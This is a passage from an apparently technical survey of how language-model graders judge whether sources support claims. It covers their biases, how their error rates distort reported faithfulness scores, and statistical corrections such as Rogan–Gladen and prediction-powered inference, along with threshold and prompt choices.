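In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, an early test of the first problem, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied LLaMA 65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 540B. They took pairs of sentences in which the first supported the second, then replaced the first sentence's verb phrase. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the claim that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The models were 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to wrongly accept the second sentence as supported if they had separately said it was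 true.

The claims in that comparison could also differ in other ways that matter. A second experiment changed the names and kept the logic. "India exports tons of rice" supports "India exports rice", and the same inference holds with Helsinki and Granny Smith apples in place of India and rice. When McKenna and colleagues swapped in common but unrelated names, GPT-3.5's true positive rate fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. LLaMA's fell by 15 points and PaLM's by 24. The models had apparently been accepting many supported claims because they recognized them rather than because they followed the inference.

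More recent models fail in the opposite way when researchers alter the text the models are supposed to follow. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models judge whether an answer matched a reference answer. In one example, the reference answer to a question about the best goalkeeper was Gianluigi Buffon, and the researchers replaced his name, sometimes with another goalkeeper's and sometimes with an unrelated person's. The models should then accept the new name and reject Buffon. The table shows accuracy on science questions, where the effect was largest.

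| Judge | Original reference | Random replacement | Original reference | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 84.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

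The judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference, and accuracy fell most on these answers. But wrong rejections alone can't explain the lowest scores. Half of the answers contradict the new reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 36.2%, so it must also have accepted more than a quarter of the answers that contradicted the reference.

Lee and colleagues also tried replacing a reference with the answer the judge itself had given. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared, so replacing the reference did not by itself cause the drop. This is strong causal evidence that a judge's memory can override a supplied text. But the judges were comparing short answers with a reference, not looking for evidence in a document. The results for GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 also suggest that this effect is much smaller in some newer models.

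In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), two models were also less likely to accept a sourced claim when it contradicted what they had learned, even though the prompt told them to treat the source as correct. Phi-4 accepted 99% of true new facts that came with a source but only 30% of sourced updates to facts it had learned. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 65% of the new facts and 40% of the updates.

In October 2026, Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, with and without the source documents. Balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the documents and 77.5% to 79.5% with them. Providing the documents reduced the share of supported claims wrongly rejected from 43% to 15%. These figures imply that the share of unsupported claims wrongly accepted fell from roughly 42% to 28%.

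Without the document, a model can use only its own knowledge and the wording of the claim, and on this benchmark it does barely better than guessing. The comparison doesn't show how often a model's memory overrides a document it can see.

Another test by Kumar and colleagues suggests how memory might cause rejections. Without a source, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 20% of correct answers as wrong when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. They think the question led the model to produce its own answer and compare the two. This explanation is still a guess, because the two prompts also differed in wording.

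Models sometimes trust supplied text over what they remember. Shah and colleagues gave models a record that wrongly listed some replaced standards as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of 24 citations to these standards from the two abstracts alone, but it caught only one with the record. Extra text can also cause rejections. When Kumar and colleagues put a correct reference summary next to a news article, the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged rose from 31% to 70%. The judge may have treated anything missing from the reference summary as unsupported.

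### Verdicts that graders avoid

Some graders can answer that the evidence is insufficient or conflicting, but they don't always do so when they should. One dataset pairs the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" with evidence that masks are safe for healthy people and a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The correct label is "conflicting", but a panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

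The example comes from *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026). Xu gave four newer models claims from two datasets, AVeriTeC and VitaminC-Mixed, along with all the relevant evidence, so a failed search can't explain the errors. AVeriTeC has real claims that people had fact-checked, and VitaminC-Mixed creates conflicts by joining passages that support a claim with passages that refute it. The table shows how often each model answered "supported" or "refuted" when the correct label was "conflicting" or "insufficient".

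| Judge | AVeriTeC, conflicting | AVeriTeC, insufficient | VitaminC-Mixed, conflicting | VitaminC-Mixed, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 38% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 24% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 36% | 48% |

The prompt encouraged the "conflicting" verdict with detailed rules and three worked examples. When Xu used a prompt that only named the four verdicts, the error rate on conflicting claims rose to between 59% and 64%.

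Failing to notice the conflict explains only some of these errors. In a separate conversation, Xu asked each model whether the evidence contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes and quoted each side for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims it had judged one-sidedly. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. These two models could often recognize the conflict when asked, but they may not have recognized it while choosing a verdict. The check was unreliable for the other two models.

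The reluctance is well documented on these two datasets, although nobody has independently confirmed the "conflicting" labels, and the AVeriTeC figures for insufficient evidence come from only 35 claims. The cause of the reluctance is unknown. Xu mentions a theory that training rewards a lucky guess more than admitting uncertainty, but does not test it.

Only some of these errors matter for a support grader with two verdicts. When the evidence is insufficient or conflicting, answering "supported" is a false positive, but answering "refuted" correctly rejects the claim. Xu's rates count both answers as errors, so they are upper limits on the rate of false positives from this cause.

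A model may also give a firm verdict when it has no evidence. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) asked Llama 3.1 to check claims without giving it any documents. It answered "Not Enough Evidence" for nearly half of them and judged the rest from its own knowledge. This was not necessarily a mistake, because the task was to check whether the claims were true. A support grader that did the same would be wrong, because its task is to check whether the source supports the claim.

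### Agreement and high marks

Graders might also lean towards approval regardless of the claim and source. This bias could lead a grader to call a passage about cleaning fish tanks relevant to the query "do goldfish grow".

The main evidence for this is the relevance study by Yu and colleagues. When its four models gave yes-or-no judgments, they overrated 19% to 45% of the passages and underrated only 2% to 11%. These percentages are of all passages, and most passages in such collections are irrelevant, so there is far more room to overrate than to underrate. The figures show inflated results on this material, but they aren't enough on their own to show a general tendency to overrate.

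Yu and colleagues also showed the models pairs of passages in both orders and asked them to choose the better one. The models chose the worse passage both times in only 4% to 10% of pairs, but their choice changed with the order in 24% to 45%. This suggests that the models had trouble telling good passages from weak ones more often than they preferred the weak ones.

Confidence scores were about as high for wrong verdicts as for right ones, so they did not reveal the errors. In the yes-or-no task, every model's average confidence was above 95% for both. Xu's panel had an average confidence of 0.90 when it wrongly took a side on conflicting evidence and 0.93 when it correctly gave a one-sided verdict.

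*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found that models often agreed with opposite statements on a personality questionnaire, such as being extraverted and being introverted. On a five-point scale, this tendency to agree averaged 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about zero for people. GPT-4 scored 0.6, within the normal human range. All three models are old, and the questionnaire did not involve checking claims against a source.

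A common explanation is that training on human approval may teach models to agree, but the evidence for this in graders is thin. In the tests by McKenna and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had gone through such training, while LLaMA and PaLM had not. We can calculate from their precision and true positive rates that GPT-3.5 accepted over 40% more pairs than either of the other models. But the three models came from different companies and differed in many other ways, so the training may not be the reason. All three relied on memory to a similar degree, so that error does not require approval training.

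The results for newer graders are also evidence against a consistent bias in one direction, since the same four models were lenient in the legal test and strict in the citation test. If approval training does push graders towards acceptance, the prompt and the material can evidently outweigh its effect.

### Text from the same model family

A GPT grader might accept an unsupported claim written by another GPT model but reject an equally unsupported one written by Claude. *FACTS Grounding* averages across graders to guard against this kind of favoritism, but that doesn't show that the favoritism occurs.

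The closest evidence on whether language models favor machine-written text comes from relevance judgments. Yu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Balog, Metzler and Qin that found no general preference for such text, even when the judge and the writer came from the same model family. This finding may not carry over to judgments of support, so favoritism there remains conjecture.

Testing whether graders favor claims from their own model family would require claims from several families, with reliable human labels, and graders from the same families. The test would have to compare error rates separately for supported and unsupported claims, because a grader might pass more of its own family's claims only because more of them are supported. Even a higher false positive rate for the grader's own family could have another cause. Related models often learn the same facts and mistakes, so a grader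 might accept an unsupported claim because the claim matches what the grader learned in training.

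## What the errors do to reported scores, and how to correct them

Benchmarks and audits usually report the share of claims or responses that a grader accepts or rejects. Either figure is wrong unless the grader's false positives and false negatives cancel out. Godbole and Jia measured how far off such figures are for individual systems by comparing the share of a system's claims that each grader rejected with the share that people had labeled unsupported.

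The table shows the result for one of the six systems that wrote the interview summaries in TofuEval-MediaSum. A summary counts as faulty if at least one of its claims is unsupported.

| Judged by | Unsupported claims | Faulty summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Bespoke-7B | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 24.8% | 64.4% |
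| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 31.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo understated the claim figure by 12.9 points and the summary figure by 29.8, its largest errors for any system on this dataset. MiniCheck-RoBERTa overstated the summary figure by 29.8 points. Depending on which grader's report they saw, readers could conclude that a fifth or four fifths of the summaries are faulty, even though the five graders have similar balanced accuracies on this dataset (66% to 72%). Part of GPT-4 Turbo's underestimate may come from labeling errors, since Seo and colleagues found many doubtful "unsupported" labels in this dataset.

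A grader's error on one dataset doesn't predict its error on another. On the city council summaries of TofuEval-MeetingBank, GPT-4 Turbo's claim figures were within 4 points of the human figures for all six systems. GPT-3.5 Turbo was lenient on the interviews but overstated the error rate on the council summaries by 10 to 21 points.

Rankings were more reliable, but not perfect. By the human labels, the system in the table had the most faulty summaries of the six, but GPT-4 Turbo flagged the fewest in it. The human ranking could itself be partly due to chance, since there were only about 100 summaries per system. Across eight datasets, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged about 26% of pairs of systems and Bespoke-7B about 20%, either reporting a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none or missing one that they showed. No grader reversed a significant difference.

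### Errors compound in long responses

The summary figures are further off than the claim figures because a summary passes only if every claim in it passes. If a grader's errors on different claims are independent, a response with $n$ claims, $k$ of them unsupported, passes with probability

$$TPR^{\,n-k} \times FPR^{\,k}$$

The table applies this to error rates typical of the decision models on LLM-AggreFact (TPR 89%, FPR 33%) and to GPT-4 Turbo's error rates on the interview summaries (TPR 96.3%, FPR 59.3%).

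| Claims in the response | Decision model: all supported | Decision model: one unsupported | GPT-4 Turbo: all supported | GPT-4 Turbo: one unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% pass | 33% pass | 96% pass | 59% pass |
| 3 | 70% | 26% | 89% | 55% |
| 10 | 31% | 12% | 69% | 42% |
| 30 | 3% | 1% | 32% | 20% |

A grader that accepts many unsupported claims can still fail most long responses that are fully supported. The decision model accepts a third of unsupported claims, yet it passes only 31% of ten-claim responses in which every claim is supported. Longer answers therefore score lower even when they are just as faithful. A system that writes fully supported three-claim answers would score 70%, while one that writes fully supported ten-claim answers would score 31%.

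The grader's errors within a response are probably not independent. If a source is hard to search, the grader may wrongly reject several claims that cite it, so that several errors cause only one response to fail. In the extreme case, where the grader wrongly rejects either all of a response's claims or none, 89% of fully supported responses would pass. The true pass rate for fully supported responses with ten claims should be between 31% and 89%.

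Mistakes in human labels compound too. An annotator who wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims would mark about 18% of fully supported ten-claim responses as faulty.

### Averaging several judges

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* avoids this multiplication because each of its three judges gives one verdict on the whole answer. The judges still make errors on whole answers, and a benchmark of single claims, such as LLM-AggreFact, doesn't measure those errors.

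The published score is the average of the judges' verdicts, so its bias is the average of their biases. Averaging therefore helps when some judges are lenient and others strict, but does little when all are lenient or all are strict.

The five graders that Godbole and Jia tested show both outcomes for the system in the first table. On the interviews, their average estimate is that 18.4% of its claims are unsupported, close to the human figure of 19.2%. On the council meetings, all five overstated its error rate, with an average estimate of 25.5% against a human figure of 14.0%.

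### Working back from the pass rate

If a grader's error rates are known, a short calculation recovers the true share of supported claims. It starts from the formula for the pass rate $p$, where $b$ is again the base rate:

$$p = b \cdot TPR + (1-b)(1-TNR)$$

Collecting the terms in $b$ gives $p + TNR - 1 = b\,(TPR + TNR - 1)$, so

$$b = \frac{p + TNR - 1}{TPR + TNR - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, devised to estimate a disease's prevalence from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is Youden's J.

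Take the typical judge of programming feedback, with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%. It passed 94.425% of the feedback in the worked example, and the correction gives

$$b = \frac{0.94425 + 0.25 - 1}{0.96 + 0.25 - 1} = \frac{0.19425}{0.21} = 92.5\%$$

which is the right answer. But the result depends heavily on the TNR. If the TNR is really 20%, the invalid share is 9.8% instead of 7.5%, and if it is 30%, the invalid share is 6.1%. Errors in the pass rate grow as well, because the formula divides them by J. With a J of 0.21, each point of error in $p$ becomes almost five points in the corrected figure.

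### What a published citation score could mean

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) gives support scores for research reports that 14 language models wrote with web search. A language model gave each citation a 1 if the source supported the claim or was consistent with it, and a 0 if the source contradicted the claim, didn't contain it or left it uncertain. Among the leading commercial models, 39% to 77% of citations scored a 1. People reviewed 50 to 100 of the grader's verdicts to calibrate it, but the paper doesn't report its false positive or false negative rate.

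Without those rates, the scores are hard to interpret. The table corrects three of the scores using error rates that other studies measured for other graders. The first two sets of rates come from Leung and colleagues' citation test, and the third is Reader A's average on LLM-AggreFact.

| Report written by | Published score | Corrected with GPT-5.4-mini's rates | Corrected with GPT-OSS-120B's rates | Corrected with Reader A's rates |
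|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 93% | 147% (impossible) | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.7% | 50% | 89% | 26% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.9% | 37% | 72% | 10% |

GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% could mean that anywhere from a quarter to nearly nine tenths of its citations are supported. This range can be narrowed because a pass rate is a weighted average of the TPR and the FPR, so it has to lie between them. The grader passed 76.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations, so the grader's TPR must be at least about 77%. In a separate experiment that allowed GPT-5.4 up to 150 tool calls, the grader passed only 16.7% of the model's citations, so the grader's FPR can't be much above 17%. If the grader's error rates were the same for every report, these limits rule out the last two columns and put GPT-5.4's true share between 37% and 62%.

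In that experiment, more searching was also associated with worse citations. GPT-5.4's score fell from 78.6% with two tool calls to 16.7% with 150. Constant grader error rates can't explain the fall, because they shrink differences between scores instead of creating them. But the error rates may have changed if the longer searches led to claims whose evidence was harder to find.

Correcting for grader errors does not fix mistakes in how the pipeline pairs claims with sources. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. If the writer meant the citation for the last sentence only, the grader may correctly find that the source does not support the earlier ones, even though they should not have been checked against it.

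Adding a second grader can show this kind of uncertainty without resolving it. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from Reddit users' comments. They used two automated checkers to test whether the comments supported the claims attributed to them. Both checkers found claims they could not trace to the cited comments, but they disagreed so much that Goyal and colleagues treat neither rate as precise. The true rate may also lie outside the range between two such estimates. On the interview summaries, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-7B gave different error rates for the system in the first table, both below the human figure.

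### How uncertain a corrected score is

A developer usually estimates the TPR and TNR from a calibration set, a small set of claims with human labels, so both are uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (a different group from the one behind *Judging Against the Reference*), give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. For $n$ graded claims and a calibration set with $m_1$ supported and $m_0$ unsupported claims, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

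$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-b)^2\,\dfrac{TNR(1-TNR)}{m_0} + b^2\,\dfrac{TPR(1-TPR)}{m_1}}{(TPR + TNR - 1)^2}$$

The three terms in the numerator represent the uncertainty in the pass rate, the TNR and the TPR. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of its center. To make the interval reliable in small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary incorrect verdict to each class of the calibration set, and shift the center slightly.

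In a simulation of a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 70%, using 1,000 graded items and 200 labeled ones, intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true share, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. But corrected intervals can be wide. When Lee and colleagues estimated how often users preferred each of six chatbots, the intervals spanned 18 to 27 points.

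The margins of error are much wider for a weak judge. Suppose the typical feedback judge grades 4,000 items, and people label a random 400 others, of which 30 are invalid. The formula gives a margin of almost 11 points, so the invalid share could be anything from 0% to 18%. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of only 2.6 points, so in this case the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

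Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone. If the TPR and TNR are equal, the judge can grade as many items as needed, and roughly half the items are good, both rates must exceed about 85%. If 92.5% of the items are good, both must exceed about 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on users' preferences between chatbots met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

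### Prediction-powered inference

An alternative called prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate the two error rates at all. It measures the judge's pass-rate drift on the labeled items and subtracts it from the pass rate on the rest:

$$b_{PPI} = p - (\text{pass rate on labeled items} - \text{share of labeled items that are supported})$$

There is no division by J, so a weak judge doesn't magnify the noise. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and adds a correction from the judge, with a weight $\lambda$:

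$$b_{PPI++} = \text{share of labeled items that are supported} + \lambda\,(p - \text{pass rate on labeled items})$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the human estimate alone, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is ordinary PPI. The method uses the $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that PPI++ has the smallest variance achievable for yes-or-no verdicts.

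The table compares 95% margins calculated with the published variance formulas, again with 4,000 graded items and 400 random labels. The second judge has Reader A's error rates on REVEAL, where 23% of the claims are supported.

| Method | Typical feedback judge | Reader A on REVEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.6 points | ±4.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.9 | ±5.0 |
| PPI | ±3.1 | ±4.0 |
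| PPI++ | ±2.5 | ±3.2 |

PPI++ narrows the margin of error by more than a fifth compared with using the human labels alone when the Judge is the better one, but barely narrows it when the judge is the weak one. Getting the larger reduction from human labels alone would take about 270 more of them.

PPI assumes that the labeled items are a random sample of the items under test, and its estimate can be wrong when they aren't. Suppose a developer builds a calibration set in which half the feedback is invalid. The typical judge's drift on that set is +35.5 points, and subtracting this from a pass rate of 94.4% gives 59% valid instead of 92.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 92.5%, because the judge's TPR and TNR don't depend on the share of valid items in the set. Lee and colleagues found the same in simulations, where only their method stayed unbiased when the two sets had different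 shares of correct items.

PPI++ is therefore the better choice for someone who can label a random sample of the claims being scored. Rogan–Gladen suits someone who must reuse a calibration set whose share of supported claims differs from that of the claims being scored. Jain and colleagues, who studied the feedback judges, use a regression instead.

The Rogan–Gladen correction's advantage depends on the error rates staying the same when the share of supported claims changes. Lee and colleagues built that assumption into their simulations, but it often fails for support graders. On LLM-AggreFact, Readers A and B accepted a much larger share of the unsupported claims in datasets where most claims are supported than in other datasets. Calibrating on one kind of dataset and correcting scores on the other would give the wrong corrected score.

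### Too few unsupported examples

When most claims are supported, a random calibration set contains few unsupported ones, so the estimate of the TNR is poor. With three unsupported claims, the estimate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The typical feedback judge, whose true TNR is 25%, has a 42% chance of missing all three. The estimate would then be 0%, and the corrected share of valid feedback would be 139%. With the other three estimates, the corrected share of invalid feedback would be 5.4%, 2.5% or 1.6%, all below the true 7.5%.

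In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the calibration labels for a catalog of films included only three items that did not exist. After the correction, three of the four recommenders had a negative hallucination rate.

Godbole and Jia had similar trouble with support graders. They measured Bespoke-7B's error rates on one system's RAGTruth claims and used them to correct the scores of five other systems. On average across calibration systems, the correction helped on only one of RAGTruth's four parts, where it halved the typical error from 14.4 to 7.2 points. It increased the error on the other three, for example from 3.9 to 15.3 points on one set of news summaries. When they calibrated on the most faithful system, which made few unsupported claims, the error on those summaries reached 65.6 points. They advise against calibrating on the system with the lowest rate of unsupported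 claims.

Collecting more unsupported claims is hard because nobody knows which claims are unsupported until they are labeled. If 7.5% are, finding 30 takes about 400 labels. Planting errors takes less work, but graders may catch planted errors more easily than natural ones. The estimated TNR would then be too high, and the corrected score would overstate the text's faithfulness. Labeling only the claims that the grader rejects would be worse, because that sample contains none of the unsupported claims that it accepted.

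### Error rates that differ between systems

Comparing two systems with one calibration set is risky, because a grader may judge one system's text more accurately than the other's. The correction divides the difference between their pass rates by J, so it enlarges any difference caused by the grader's errors along with the real one.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go. Mistral Large judged whether two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had answered biology exam questions correctly. The task tested correctness rather than support by a source, but the arithmetic is the same. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

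| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17 to −8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −64 to +53 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +6 to +24 |

The raw verdicts ranked the wrong model higher. Using one shared correction for both models more than doubled the error, and the interval excluded zero, so the wrong ranking looked statistically significant. Calibrating separately for each model removed that false significance but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated the gap between them, and its interval just missed the true value.

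The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, a large enough difference for anyone who checked to notice the problem. On math questions, the difference in J could have been due to chance and the models were almost tied, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates on each system with intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between the systems.

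Support graders' errors can also differ between systems. When GPT-4 Turbo graded RAGTruth's summaries of recent news, it overstated the lowest error rate among the small models that wrote them by 7.3 points, and the lowest among the larger models by 0.8 points. Applying the same correction to every system can't remove a gap like that.

### A grader that flags nothing

If a grader accepts every claim, $p$ is 1 and the correction becomes $TNR/(TPR + TNR - 1)$. This is never less than 1, so the corrected score implies that every claim is supported, regardless of how many actually are.

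*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case in a commercial assistant that takes food and drink orders. The assistant's automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The paper concludes that a gate with no failures gives no information about the true defect rate unless people also check the conversations.

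For 125 of 220 conversations, the language model behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug. But the developers had never connected those notes or the model's quality scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Sending a few conversations with known defects through the whole system would have revealed this fault, but testing the model alone would not.

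## Changing the balance with prompts, claim splitting, panels and thresholds

Correcting a grader's average score doesn't change its individual verdicts. If the grader accepts an unsupported claim, readers still see that claim, however accurate the corrected average is. A developer can change the verdicts by moving the grader's threshold, rewriting its prompt, splitting claims into parts or combining several graders.

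Many of these changes make the grader stricter, so it accepts fewer unsupported claims but rejects more supported ones. A change improves the grader only if it helps the grader tell supported claims from unsupported ones, which should raise balanced accuracy. But balanced accuracy can also rise without any such improvement, when a very lenient grader becomes moderately stricter. The signal-detection measure $d'$ is a useful second check because, if the theory holds, moving the threshold doesn't change it.

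### Setting a threshold from the costs

Suppose a grader gives the probability $q$ that a claim is supported. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of accepting an unsupported claim and $c_{FN}$ the cost of rejecting a supported one. Accepting the claim then has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,c_{FP}$, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $q\,c_{FN}$. Accepting is cheaper when

$$(1-q)\,c_{FP} < q\,c_{FN}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

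If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5, the usual default.

If publishing an unsupported claim does nine times as much harm as dropping a supported one, a filter that removes doubtful claims before publication should keep only those whose probability of being supported is at least 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9.

A review queue works differently because an expert reads the claims that the grader rejects. Suppose the expert spends 5 minutes on each claim in the queue, and an unsupported claim that never reaches the queue takes 20 minutes to fix later. A wrong rejection wastes 5 minutes, and a wrong acceptance adds 15 minutes because it takes 20 instead of 5, so the threshold is 15/(15 + 5), or 0.75. If the later fix took only 8 minutes, the threshold would fall to 3/(3 + 5), or 0.375, and the expert would see only claims that are probably unsupported. Wrong rejections may also do harm beyond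 the wasted minutes because, as Hobbs and Hinson point out, they lead people to ignore the checker.

Moving the threshold takes no extra computation, but it reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested accept about 89% of supported claims and 33% of unsupported ones. If signal-detection theory describes them well, a threshold strict enough to accept only 5% of unsupported claims would accept only about 51% of supported ones.

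### When the probability is wrong

The rule works only if $q$ is accurate, meaning that about 80% of the claims with a $q$ of 0.8 are supported. In the relevance study by Yu and colleagues, the models' average confidence was above 95% for both right and wrong verdicts, so raising a threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would have changed little.

Decision models do better, but their probabilities can still be inaccurate. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* compared Jev's probabilities with human labels on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. In one group of about 50 claims, Jev's average probability of support was 5%, but 29% of the claims were supported. If a wrong rejection is four times as bad as a wrong acceptance, the threshold for accepting a claim is 0.2. That threshold would reject these claims, although accepting them would do less harm on average. Near the top of the scale, Jev's probabilities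 were slightly too high.

Some graders provide no usable probability. OpenAI does not release word probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, the frontier model in the same study. Confidence expressed in the model's text may not match how often its judgments are correct.

A grader's probabilities can be accurate on one text and wrong on another, because the chance that a claim is supported depends on the base rate $b$, the share of claims in the text that are supported. If the grader's evidence is equally informative in both texts, the odds of support change in proportion to $b/(1-b)$. A claim with a 90% chance of support in a text where half the claims are supported has odds of 9 to 1. In a text where only 18% are supported, the same evidence gives odds of about 2 to 1, or a 66% chance.

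The usual fix is calibration, which uses human-labeled claims to learn how often claims with each score are supported, then replaces the scores with those frequencies. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a production pipeline that scores each answer and then calibrates the score. Calibration makes the cost rule usable, but if it keeps the claims in the same order, it can't make the scores better at separating supported claims from unsupported ones.

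A developer could also withhold every claim the grader is unsure about. When Jev judged only the 35% of claims on which it was most confident, it accepted 2.1% of the unsupported claims among them. The published figures imply that a filter that also withheld the other 65% would pass about 1% of all unsupported claims and 23% of all supported ones. At the ordinary threshold, Jev passes 23% of unsupported claims and 82% of supported ones.

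### A filter tuned to protect its users

*Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that deliberately favors false negatives over false positives. The software maps public debates about energy projects such as wind farms. One language model extracts arguments from articles, transcripts and posts, and a second checks whether the sources support each argument. The developers wanted above all to keep unsupported arguments from users, so they tried several prompts and chose a strict one.

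On 739 test arguments, the filter rejected 75% of the bad ones but accepted only 45% of the good ones. The published precision figures imply that about 65% of the arguments were good. Out of every 100 arguments, the filter would therefore show users about 29 good ones and 9 bad ones, and withhold about 36 good ones and 26 bad ones. This would reduce the share of bad arguments users see from about 35% to 23%.

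Under the cost rule, that is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does about 1.4 to 3.3 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Of the arguments the filter accepts, 77% are good, so showing them makes sense only if the threshold is below 0.77, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3.3. Of the arguments it rejects, 58% are good, so withholding them makes sense only if the ratio is at least 1.4. If showing a bad argument were ten times as harmful as losing a good one, the least harmful policy with this filter would be to show no arguments.

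Chenene and colleagues had a good reason to prefer strictness, but the filter's balanced accuracy is only 60%. It separates supported from unsupported claims so poorly that it is worth using only when the relative harm of false positives and false negatives falls within a narrow range.

### Telling the grader what to check

In the legal citation test, Verma wrote a second prompt to address the mistakes models made with the first. In it, Verma told them to look for any quoted words on the cited page and to judge whether that page supported the specific statement, not just its topic. Verma also told them not to write that the page "expressly states" something unless the same words or a close paraphrase appeared there. The prompt included one worked example of a citation to the wrong page.

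The table shows both error rates for six of the fourteen model configurations on court opinions, again with "supported" as the positive class.

| Grader | Wrong page accepted (FPR): first prompt | Second prompt | Valid citation rejected (FNR): first prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6% | 33.8% | 11.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 22.5% | 34.9% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 44.5% | 31.2% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
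| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.5% | 48.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.8% | 22.1% | 11.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 32.3% | 11.0% | 13.7% |

All fourteen configurations accepted fewer wrong pages and rejected more valid citations. Most also got better at telling the two apart. Balanced accuracy on these errors rose for thirteen of the fourteen on court opinions and for eleven on legal briefs, and $d'$ rose for twelve on court opinions. Verma's conclusion that the prompt made the models more skeptical but not more selective fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got worse overall, but is too harsh for most of the others.

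A text search would not have produced the whole gain. The share of wrong pages that GPT-5 caught rose by 14 percentage points when the citation contained a quotation and by 10.5 points when it did not.

Whether the new prompt is worth using depends on how rare bad citations are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations give the wrong page. With the new prompt, GPT-5 would accept about 7 fewer of them but reject about 50 more valid citations. The prompt would be worth using only if a missed error were more than about eight times as harmful as a false alarm. Claude Opus 4.6 would accept about 8 fewer bad citations and reject about 10 more valid ones, so a missed error would need to be only 1.3 times as harmful.

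### Giving the grader examples

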